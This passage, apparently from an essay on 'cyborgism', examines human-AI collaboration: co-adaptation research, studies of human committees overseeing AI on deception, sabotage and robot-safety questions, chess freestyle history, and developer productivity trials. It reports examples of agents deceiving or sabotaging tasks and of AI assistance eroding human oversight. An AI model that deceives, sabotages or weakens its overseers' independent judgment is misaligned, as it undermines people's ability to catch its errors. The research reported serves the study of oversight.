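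The notes also stop being purely hers once she writes with the model. Suppose she starts with 1,000 pages of her own and adds 500 pages a year, of which the model writes four fifths. If she retrains the model on the whole collection after five years, it will have written 2,000 of the 3,500 pages, or 57 per cent. She approved every page, but approving a sentence is a weaker sign of what she thinks than writing it.

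Training a model on her choices creates a further problem. In the comments on the post, one reader warned that talking to a language model for hours at a time seems dangerous. Another replied that this doesn't apply to a base model that has only learned to predict text, since its predictions never affected its future inputs, but added that two of janus's ideas, training on a user's interaction data and on human feedback, might bring the danger back. A model trained on the text she keeps will get better at producing text she keeps. She keeps text because it is true or useful, but also because it flatters her or she is tired, and the training data doesn't separate these reasons.

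The plans in *Cyborgism* move from personal models to groups of people who share them, which the post calls "hiveminds". Suppose Alice does her research with a model that Ben has trained on his notes. A cyborg could be defined as a system that only human preferences coordinate, or as one that only its user steers. These definitions are equivalent when one person works with their own model. But the leanings in Ben's model are human preferences, so Alice's work could meet the first definition while Ben steers part of it without her noticing. Ben may not know he is doing so, or may have changed his mind since he trained the model. If ten people use his model, they may also mistake their agreement for independent support when it all comes from Ben.

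The post proposes eventually adding brain recordings and eye tracking to the prompt. These could give the model a richer idea of what the user is thinking than typed text does, but she doesn't choose them the way she chooses what to type. If a gruesome continuation holds her gaze for two seconds, the software may mistake her shock for interest and produce more of the same. Her brain activity and eye movements would then be directing the text, even though she might want it to go somewhere else.

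Some people see brain-computer interfaces as a route to safety because a faster connection might let humans keep up with AI by joining it. So far the clearest benefits are medical. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes how AI-assisted interfaces have taken people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, from spelling out words letter by letter to conversational text and natural-sounding speech. Philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that implants would do nearly as much for healthy people. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen and keyboard. Our eyes already take in information faster than we can make sense of it. Brains also represent ideas differently from one another, so nobody can simply copy a thought from one head to another. If Bostrom is right, a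 faster connection would give a cyborg more information without improving her judgment. An implant might also change her directly. *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of these interfaces, warns that accidental changes to the brain may affect how someone understands who they are, and that the long-term effects are unknown.

### The argument for adapting to each other

Gutoreva and colleagues start from many of the same worries but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if AI changes the people who use it, treating it as an outside system for humans to constrain makes little sense. They think safety has to come from designing the human and the AI as one system in which each keeps the other in check, an approach they call co-regulation.

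Gutoreva and colleagues argue, in part, that supervision comes too late. Recommendation systems and assistants select and frame what a person sees before she thinks about it. Some researchers call this "System 0", by analogy with psychology's fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. A supervisor who approves every output still can't correct for options she never saw. Ordinary supervision also assumes that she can take back control when something goes wrong. Gutoreva and colleagues think this assumption fails once the tool has changed how she would supervise it. They acknowledge that System 0 still lacks direct evidence and that nobody has validated their own framework.

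In their design, people keep responsibility for goals, values and interpretation, while AI looks for patterns and combines information. They want systems to show where claims come from and how uncertain they are, make sources easy to compare, and prompt the user to check when the stakes are high. Kees and janus could accept most of this. The main disagreement is about whether to resist changes in the human or plan for them, as Engelbart hoped to do in 1962.

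Planning for these changes requires a way to tell good ones from bad ones, and co-regulation doesn't provide it. A thermostat and a boiler can regulate each other well even when someone has set the wrong temperature. The human and the AI also adapt at very different speeds. Gutoreva and colleagues consider this objection and reply that people often coordinate well with partners who contribute unequally. That is true, but many deployed models adapt to a user within a conversation and otherwise change only when a company updates them. Over several years, the human may do most of the lasting adapting.

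Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, tested mutual adaptation in a small simulation. An AI had 80 steps to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles, but could see only the three-by-three area around it. Its partner could see the whole map and send short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. The pair reached the goal 85.5 per cent of the time when both could adapt, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI could. They also developed message conventions that nobody had designed, which Li and Song report worked 84 per cent better than handmade ones. An outsider would have to learn these conventions before checking the pair's reasoning.

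The method includes an explicit limit on how much the human may change. During training, it adds this penalty:

$$\lambda_H \,\big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^H \,\|\, \pi^H_0) - \tau_H \,\big]_+$$

$\pi^H_0$ is how the human partner behaved at the start, $\pi^H$ is how it behaves now, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference. The penalty is zero until the difference exceeds an allowance, $\tau_H$. While the difference stays above the allowance, the weight $\lambda_H$ keeps rising. A similar penalty limits changes in the AI.

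This is the most precise answer anyone has offered to the question of how far a person should be allowed to drift, but it limits only the amount of change. Suppose a researcher used to choose the careful one of two methods half the time and now chooses it nine times in ten. The difference is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

If she now chose the careless method nine times in ten, the figure would also be 0.53 bits. A strict allowance would stop her from improving just as much as from getting worse.

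The experiment is also weak evidence for letting people adapt. The comparison system lacked several other parts of the method, including an instructor that gave advice, so the human side's adaptation may not explain the whole gain. Li and Song then tried 15 variations, and none succeeded more than 15.6 per cent of the time. They don't explain why these results are so far below the main one. A looser pair of allowances succeeded 15.6 per cent of the time and a tight one 6.3 per cent. But all 15 success rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 attempts per variation instead of the 500 the paper describes. If so, the looser pair succeeded five times and the tight one twice.

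Li and Song also report that mutual adaptation improved safety by 23 per cent. By safety they mean performance under unfamiliar conditions, including fewer collisions, which is useful in a maze but has little to do with who is in control. The human partner was a program that occasionally updated its message conventions and garbled about one message token in twenty. Li and Song acknowledge that they tested no people and only short interactions, and that someone still has to decide how far an AI should be able to shape human behaviour. Their experiment couldn't inform that decision, because the program shared a single reward with the AI and had no separate aims for the AI to change.

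## Does adding a human improve the result?

A researcher who stays in control and keeps all her skills may still make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with advice from an AI, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. When the same set-up was used for identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its advice.

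The AI helped people in both tasks, but the pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone only in the bird task. This stronger result is called complementarity. The weaker one, in which a person does better with an AI than without it, is called augmentation, and many studies measure only augmentation.

Augmentation can be enough when a person has to stay involved anyway. The law may require a doctor to make the diagnosis, or a cyborgist may think an agent is too dangerous to use alone. But without complementarity, the person and AI together are less accurate than the AI alone, by four percentage points in the case of the hotel reviews.

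### Opportunity and risk

A human-AI pair can only beat its better member if the two make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures this with two quantities. The opportunity, $\Omega$, is the share of questions that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong. The risk, $R$, is the share that the human gets wrong and the AI gets right.

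Let $B$ be the share that both get right. The human's accuracy is then $B + \Omega$ and the AI's is $B + R$. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, scores $B + \Omega + R$. Its gain over the better source is

$$(B + \Omega + R) - \big(B + \max\{\Omega, R\}\big) = \min\{\Omega, R\}.$$

Shi and colleagues compared committees of three people with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic. As percentages of all questions, the results were:

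| | Humans right | Humans wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| **AI wrong** | 12.7 | 22.0 |

The committees were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions and the model on 65.3 per cent. A perfect selector choosing between their answers would be right on 78.0 per cent, which is 12.7 points more than the model and 15.5 points more than the committees.

Two judges who are each right 65 per cent of the time gain nothing from each other if they fail on the same questions. If the committees' mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's, the committees would have been right where Sonnet was wrong on $0.625 \times 0.347$, or about 21.7 per cent, of the questions. The actual figure was nine points lower because their mistakes overlapped.

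A real selector will miss some opportunities and take some of the risks. If it picks the human on a fraction $f$ of the opportunity questions and a fraction $g$ of the risk questions, accuracy changes by $f\Omega - gR$ relative to always trusting the model. With $f = 0.6$ and $g = 0.3$, the selector would gain about three points here. A coin toss, with $f$ and $g$ both at 0.5, would lose 1.4 points.

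### The October 2026 study

To test whether people can help oversee AI, Shi and colleagues chose questions that resemble the checks a safety team might make. For some, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an agent had sabotaged its task, or whether a household robot should refuse an order. Other questions tested facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning or bias, or had raters pick which of two replies a user preferred. The 416 raters, recruited online through Prolific, gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. For each question, three people answered without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The researchers treated each group of three as a committee and used its most common answer.

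The committees added more to Sonnet than another AI did. On the questions set aside for testing, a perfect selector choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have been right 74.9 per cent of the time. A perfect selector choosing between Sonnet and the unaided committee would have been right 79.1 per cent of the time, because Sonnet was more likely to get the same questions wrong as Gemini than as the committee.

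The people were particularly good at noticing danger in the home. On one group of robot tasks, they refused 48 unsafe orders that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. But they were also too cautious. They refused 15 safe orders that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that they accepted.

A human would have less room to improve the result in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues picked datasets on which a trial model scored below 70 per cent. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8 per cent. Perfect selection by a human could have added at most 4.2 points there.

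### How help can remove what the human adds

In one form of help, Sonnet gave the rater three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 per cent without help to 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's help and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with its help, and on those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with Gemini's. On questions the models got right, help raised the committees' accuracy by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

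Gemini's help therefore made the committees two points more accurate but less useful to combine with Gemini. A perfect selector choosing between Gemini's answer and a committee's would have been right 76.6 per cent of the time with unaided committees, but only about 71.4 per cent with assisted ones.

Copying would produce this pattern. Suppose a person adopts the AI's answer on a random share $d$ of questions and uses her own judgement on the rest. Then

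$$\Omega' = (1-d)\,\Omega \quad \text{and} \quad R' = (1-d)\,R.$$

The more the human copies the AI's answers, the closer her accuracy gets to the AI's, and the less the pair can gain from combining their answers. If she copies everything, she is as accurate as the AI and adds nothing. A fall from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent corresponds to copying about 44 per cent of the time.

Sonnet always gave the raters alternatives, so they did not simply copy its answer, but they rarely used the alternatives well. When the answer Sonnet favoured was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11 per cent of those who picked from the list chose the right one on the deception questions, and 16 per cent did on the questions about users' preferences. Nobody had told them which answer Sonnet favoured. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to the person, but it filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks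 on the cultural questions. The raters mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

In one deception question, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided raters.

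AI help can also create new mistakes. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters it helped saw only subtasks. Each of these three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found the right one.

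The effect of help varied greatly between datasets. Both methods raised accuracy on the bias questions by more than 30 points, while Sonnet's list lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. The models could search the web when Shi and colleagues tested them alone on those questions, but not when helping people.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that help caused these differences, because they have no record of assigning people to the groups at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people supplying all the unaided answers about household robots. The raters were crowd workers, and experts might be better at resisting a wrong suggestion. The researchers tested each kind of help with only one model, so they can't separate its effect from the model's.

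The raters also judged finished answers to short questions, which is closer to supervising an AI than to steering one. A Loom user who reads five continuations before forming her own idea might be influenced in the same way, but the study didn't test this. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them advice, which a cyborg could easily try by writing down her own answer before she generates anything. They also cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict.

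### Choosing whom to believe

Even unaided committees can improve the result only if somebody can tell when to use their answers. Shi and colleagues tried several automatic rules, such as using whichever answer had higher confidence, or asking the human when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules scored an average of 0.3 points below the better source alone.

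Some rules helped a little. Over all the test questions, the best rules for combining Sonnet with unaided people gained 0.9 points over Sonnet alone, while a perfect selector would have gained about 12. A rule combining Gemini with people it had helped gained 1.3 points over Gemini alone, but those people's answers were slightly more accurate than the rule's.

The main problem was that confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. This separation is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's 0.68, and agreement among the human raters 0.64.

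A model can also make the same mistake every time. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 questions that the human committees had answered correctly. A rule that treats agreement between attempts as confidence will never pick the human on those questions. In the datasets on robot safety, deception and sabotage, which matter most for safety, this rule and another that chose by the content of the question missed the same 59 per cent or so of the useful human corrections. In the other five datasets, the share that both rules missed was only 3 or 4 per cent.

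Better confidence signals might improve this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which people worked with AIs that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An increase of 0.1 on a measure of this ability was associated with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the human and the AI alone. A developer could therefore make an AI a better partner without making it more accurate.

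### Deciding and creating

Earlier experiments had found that human-AI pairs usually do worse than the better of the two working alone. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences in Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. On average, pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people or AI alone.

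Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when the task was to decide between fixed options, but better by 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results involved creating, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

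This is mildly encouraging for cyborgism, because writing and research are mostly creative. But working in Loom involves both types of task, since the user produces an open-ended text mostly by choosing between continuations.

The result also depended on which partner was better alone. Pairs beat both partners by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The formula for a perfect selector can't explain this, because it treats the human and the AI alike. A more likely explanation is that a person made the final choice in more than 95 per cent of the systems. People who know more about birds than the AI probably also know when to ignore it, but people who can barely recognise a fake review don't. If so, human selection will work less well as models overtake people at more tasks.

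The 2024 review mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which includes language models, using almost entirely new studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, pairs beat people alone by 0.53. They again did worse than the better partner alone, this time by 0.35, but that figure comes from only 54 experiments because most studies didn't test the AI alone. Without eight unusual experiments, the gap shrinks to 0.20.

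In the newer review, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This favours the centaur, who divides the labour, over the cyborg, who blends it. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result only as an idea for further experiments, because studies with divided labour may differ from the rest in many other ways.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the newer review, including finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples. That model found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it examined. Vaccaro and colleagues still want larger independent checks, since different models may make similar mistakes.

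The 2024 review included only studies that scored the human alone and the AI alone, so it left out tasks that neither could do without the other. Lackenby's proof may be an example, because the agents produced the strategy but couldn't close the gap.

### Cyborg periods

Complementarity may be only a stage in the history of a field. At first, people are clearly better than AI, and AI helps them a little at most. In the "cyborg period" that follows, human-AI teams beat both unaided humans and AI alone. Eventually the AI becomes so good that adding a person makes no difference or makes the result worse. Some fields may skip the cyborg period or never leave it. The term covers any human-AI team, whoever does the steering, so it is broader than Kees and janus's "cyborg".

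The cyborg period matters for safety because people in it have more power than before and can still change course. If alignment research has such a period, much of the most useful work might happen then, even if the period is short. People could prepare by practising in fields where AI is already further ahead.

Chess is the best-known example. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but years later people working with chess programs (engines) could still beat engines playing alone. In "freestyle" tournaments, players could use any help they liked. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the June 2005 tournament using four commercial engines on three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster and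 a colleague rated above 2600, who also used computers. Hydra, a powerful special-purpose chess machine, had failed to reach the quarter-finals.

Some of the grandmasters in the event had ratings about 1,000 points higher than the winners'. In the standard rating formula, a player with that disadvantage should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{1000/400}} \approx 0.3 \text{ per cent}$$

of the points without help. Cramton and Stephen are therefore unlikely to have won through superior knowledge of chess. They may have been better at getting good moves out of their engines. One four-game final is thin evidence, however, and some people suspected that they had secret help from a leading grandmaster. Kasparov, one of the suspects, denied it and pointed out that the rules would have allowed it anyway.

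Two years later, engines were doing as well without people. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports on the sixth event in the series, which had 112 entrants. An engine called Rybka, running alone on 32 processors, won the qualifying stage. About half of all entrants had let their engines play automatically, and five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines without human help. That is about what one would expect if the human made no difference, though the entrants' computers differed too. None of the grandmasters qualified. No engine playing alone had yet won a freestyle final, and the organisers were considering slower games, partly to give the humans a better chance.

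Human-engine teams still won in 2014, when games were slower. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a two-month tournament in which all 30 entrants played each other. Anson Williams of England won with a team of helpers, and Alvin Alcala of the Philippines came second. According to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, Alcala built a large database of games and exploited the predictability of engines playing alone. Against one of them, he picked the one of his two usual opening moves that he thought gave him a better chance of winning.

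He contributed largely before the game, by choosing what kind of position the engines would have to play. The result may also reflect weak opponents more than strong teams. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, another entrant argues that doing well depended on beating the players at the bottom of the table, some of whom missed games or made decisive mistakes. After allowing for this, Ozymandia found no large gap between the top two and third place.

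Engines have improved greatly since then. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, starting with only the rules, taught itself to play at a superhuman level within 24 hours and convincingly beat a world-champion program. Chess is now a standard example of a field where people have little or nothing to add. The tournaments don't show when this became true. They suggest that teams had an advantage in 2005 and perhaps a small one in 2014, at least 17 years after a machine had beaten the world champion. So a cyborg period can continue after an AI becomes better than any human, until people can no longer find enough of the AI's mistakes to make up for their own.

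### Is alignment research in a cyborg period?

To test whether adding a human improves the result, researchers would have to give the same research problems to people alone, agents alone and human-agent pairs, with equal time and budgets. Judges would rate the results without knowing which group produced them. The pairs would have to score higher than both the people and the agents, because beating only the people would show augmentation, meaning that the agents had helped the people, and not that the people had improved on the agents' work.

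Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether a human improves the result. They found that a researcher's starting idea made little difference to their agents, but they didn't test pairs that worked together throughout. Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research sessions is more encouraging. Its best model often improved on researchers' bad steps but seldom on their good ones, so someone who always picked the better step could gain from having both options.

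Measuring opportunity and risk requires knowing the right answers. Shi and colleagues used only datasets in which at least 90 per cent of the key's answers were reliable. Many important alignment questions have no answer key yet. An experimenter could instead ask each group to predict the results of completed but unpublished studies, or plant a flaw in a study and see who finds it.

Such a test would need many problems. If agents alone were right 65 per cent of the time and pairs 70 per cent, an experimenter would need about 1,400 problems per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. (Giving both groups the same problems would reduce the number.) A test of that size is possible with ten-minute questions but not with month-long projects. The result might also apply to only one part of the work. Pairs could be best at finding flaws in a study, for example, while agents alone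 were best at coding it and people alone at choosing what to study.

The answer could also change with each new generation of models. Chess players could repeat the comparison every few months because a game produces a clear result within hours. A team choosing between two approaches to alignment may not learn for years which was better, and by then it will be using different models.

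## Does close collaboration save time or cost it?

A person can improve an AI's answer and still spend more time on it than the improvement is worth. In the speed-up formula, this time is the overhead $c$, a single number that covers several activities.

### What the overhead consists of

Someone working with a model first writes the request, including any background the model lacks. She waits for the output, reads and checks it, and fixes what is wrong. Then she has to remember what she was thinking about before she asked.

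Writing a request and regaining her thread take about as long whether the model produces one page or twenty. Reading, checking and repairing take longer the more it writes. If she makes $m$ requests at a fixed cost of $a$ minutes each, and gets back $n$ pages that take $b$ minutes each to deal with, then

$$\text{overhead} = am + bn.$$

A user who writes 20 requests at two minutes each and reads 20 pages of answers at three minutes a page spends 100 minutes. If the model's answers double in length, she spends 160 minutes, although she has asked for nothing more.

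A Loom user spends only a few seconds on each request and rarely fixes a bad continuation, because she can throw it away. She spends most of her time reading. Someone who delegates to an agent makes few requests, but she has to write a full brief for each one, and when the work comes back hours later she may have forgotten why she wanted it.

The work of checking can also grow faster than the text, because any page may contradict any other. Going from 10 pages to 40 raises the number of pairs of pages from 45 to 780. ukc10014 found that the philosophical essay needed rereading from the start to catch contradictions.

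Waiting time also grows with the amount of output. She can do something else while she waits, but she loses her train of thought when she switches away and again when she switches back. The formula already includes the model's working time as $p/s$, so $c$ excludes waiting in the calculations below.

### METR's trial of 2025

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial to measure AI's overall effect on how long programming work takes. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them \$150 an hour.

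Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, using it was optional, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

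The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off, with those in economics predicting a reduction of 39 per cent and those in machine learning 38 per cent.

The AI slowed the developers down even though they could switch it off. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism may have led the developers to overuse it. Some may also have accepted working more slowly because it was more comfortable. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the study.

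Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. They spent about 4 per cent of their time waiting and about 9 per cent reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line it wrote, and all of them said they had to change some of it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand.

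These figures give a rough estimate of the overhead. If the time without AI is 1, the time with it was 1.19. Waiting took 4 per cent of that, or about 0.05, which is the $p/s$ in the formula. Then

$$(1-p) + 0.05 + c = 1.19, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 0.14 + p.$$

Nobody measured $p$, the share of the work that the AI took over. If it was a tenth, the overhead was 0.24 of the original time. If it was half, the overhead was 0.64, well above the 0.45 at which such a pair would break even. Reviewing and cleaning up took only about 0.11, which is too little to explain the overhead even if the AI took over almost nothing. The rest must have gone to prompts, idle time and slower work elsewhere, perhaps debugging code the developers had not written. The recordings cover only some of the tasks, so this is an approximation.

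The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers already knew how to do. The maintainer of a specialised part of one project thought no agent could outperform them there. Another developer, using Git hooks for the first time, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. The projects were also old and large, with more than a million lines of code on average, and much of what a contributor needs to know about them isn't written down. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to programmers in general.

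### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

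METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than it measured, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to \$50 an hour. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20.

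A trial can miss a large effect if a few tasks are left out. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64 per cent. If the developer keeps those other two tasks out of the trial, the results will show no saving.

Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then didn't know how much time to record for each task. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from an overall speed-up of about 6 per cent and reaches about 20 per cent by filling in the missing tasks and developers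 with assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a higher estimate.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically believed AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who writes three reports in the time of one has tripled her speed, but the extra two may not have been worth writing. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

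So the trials support a slowdown for experts on familiar code in early 2025 and probably a speed-up by the end of that year, but they don't show how large the speed-up was.

### More changes, and fewer people reading them

A trial that times one developer leaves out the time colleagues spend checking the work. On most software teams, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which someone else should review before it becomes part of the product. If AI lets programmers submit twice as many changes, reviewers have twice as much to read.

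*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer and set no limit on spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

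By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Much of the rise had causes other than AI, since output went up across the company over the same months. The researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on first using AI and kept growing with use, though developers who get more done also use AI more. In METR's first trial, people with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor also worked faster with AI, but they did too few tasks to be sure of the effect.

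Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown that METR found on mature projects.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, doubling the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. On these figures, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 by April 2026, and the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

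AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to a queue for reviewers' attention rather than to worse code. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

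The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the product fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would detect hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. A high merge rate is also less informative when half of all pull requests are approved without comment. Some of the overhead disappeared because nobody was doing that part of the checking any more.

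### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version that the developer publishes for others to use. For people who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, and finally agents that work alone, output compared with no AI was:

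| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither is a good substitute for the other.

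In the kind of production function they use, with both inputs given equal weight for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is what the AI supplies and $H$ is human effort. With both at 1, $Y$ is 1. Doubling $X$ raises $Y$ to 1.21. Making $X$ a thousand times larger raises it only to 1.26, because human effort hasn't changed. This is a softer version of the limit in Amdahl's law.

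The number of releases may understate the gain, since a release can contain more improvements than it used to. But Demirer and colleagues also found that in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, new apps had become more common since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

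He and colleagues found a queue at code review, where a person has to read somebody else's code. Demirer and colleagues found that the queue extends to the decision about what to publish, and perhaps to the customers. A cyborg has the same queue in her own work, made up of text she hasn't yet read or judged.

### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

How much time a person saves also depends on how she divides the work. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied this in 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, each consultant received interview notes and data on three brands of a fictional company, and wrote a memo advising its chief executive which one to invest in. They could use GPT-4 as much as they liked. The researchers recorded how they used it, and the memos were scored on whether they chose the right brand and how persuasive they were.

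In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) sorted the consultants by who decided what to do and who decided how to do it. "Cyborgs", 60 per cent, chose what to do but let the AI determine much of how they did it. They worked with it at every stage, breaking the problem into parts and challenging its answers. "Centaurs", 14 per cent, decided both themselves and used the AI for specific jobs. "Self-automators", 27 per cent, left both decisions to the AI.

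On this description, the centaurs come closest to meeting Kees and janus's condition that only the human should steer. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. The self-automators typically pasted all the data into one prompt, and 44 per cent of them handed in the result unchanged.

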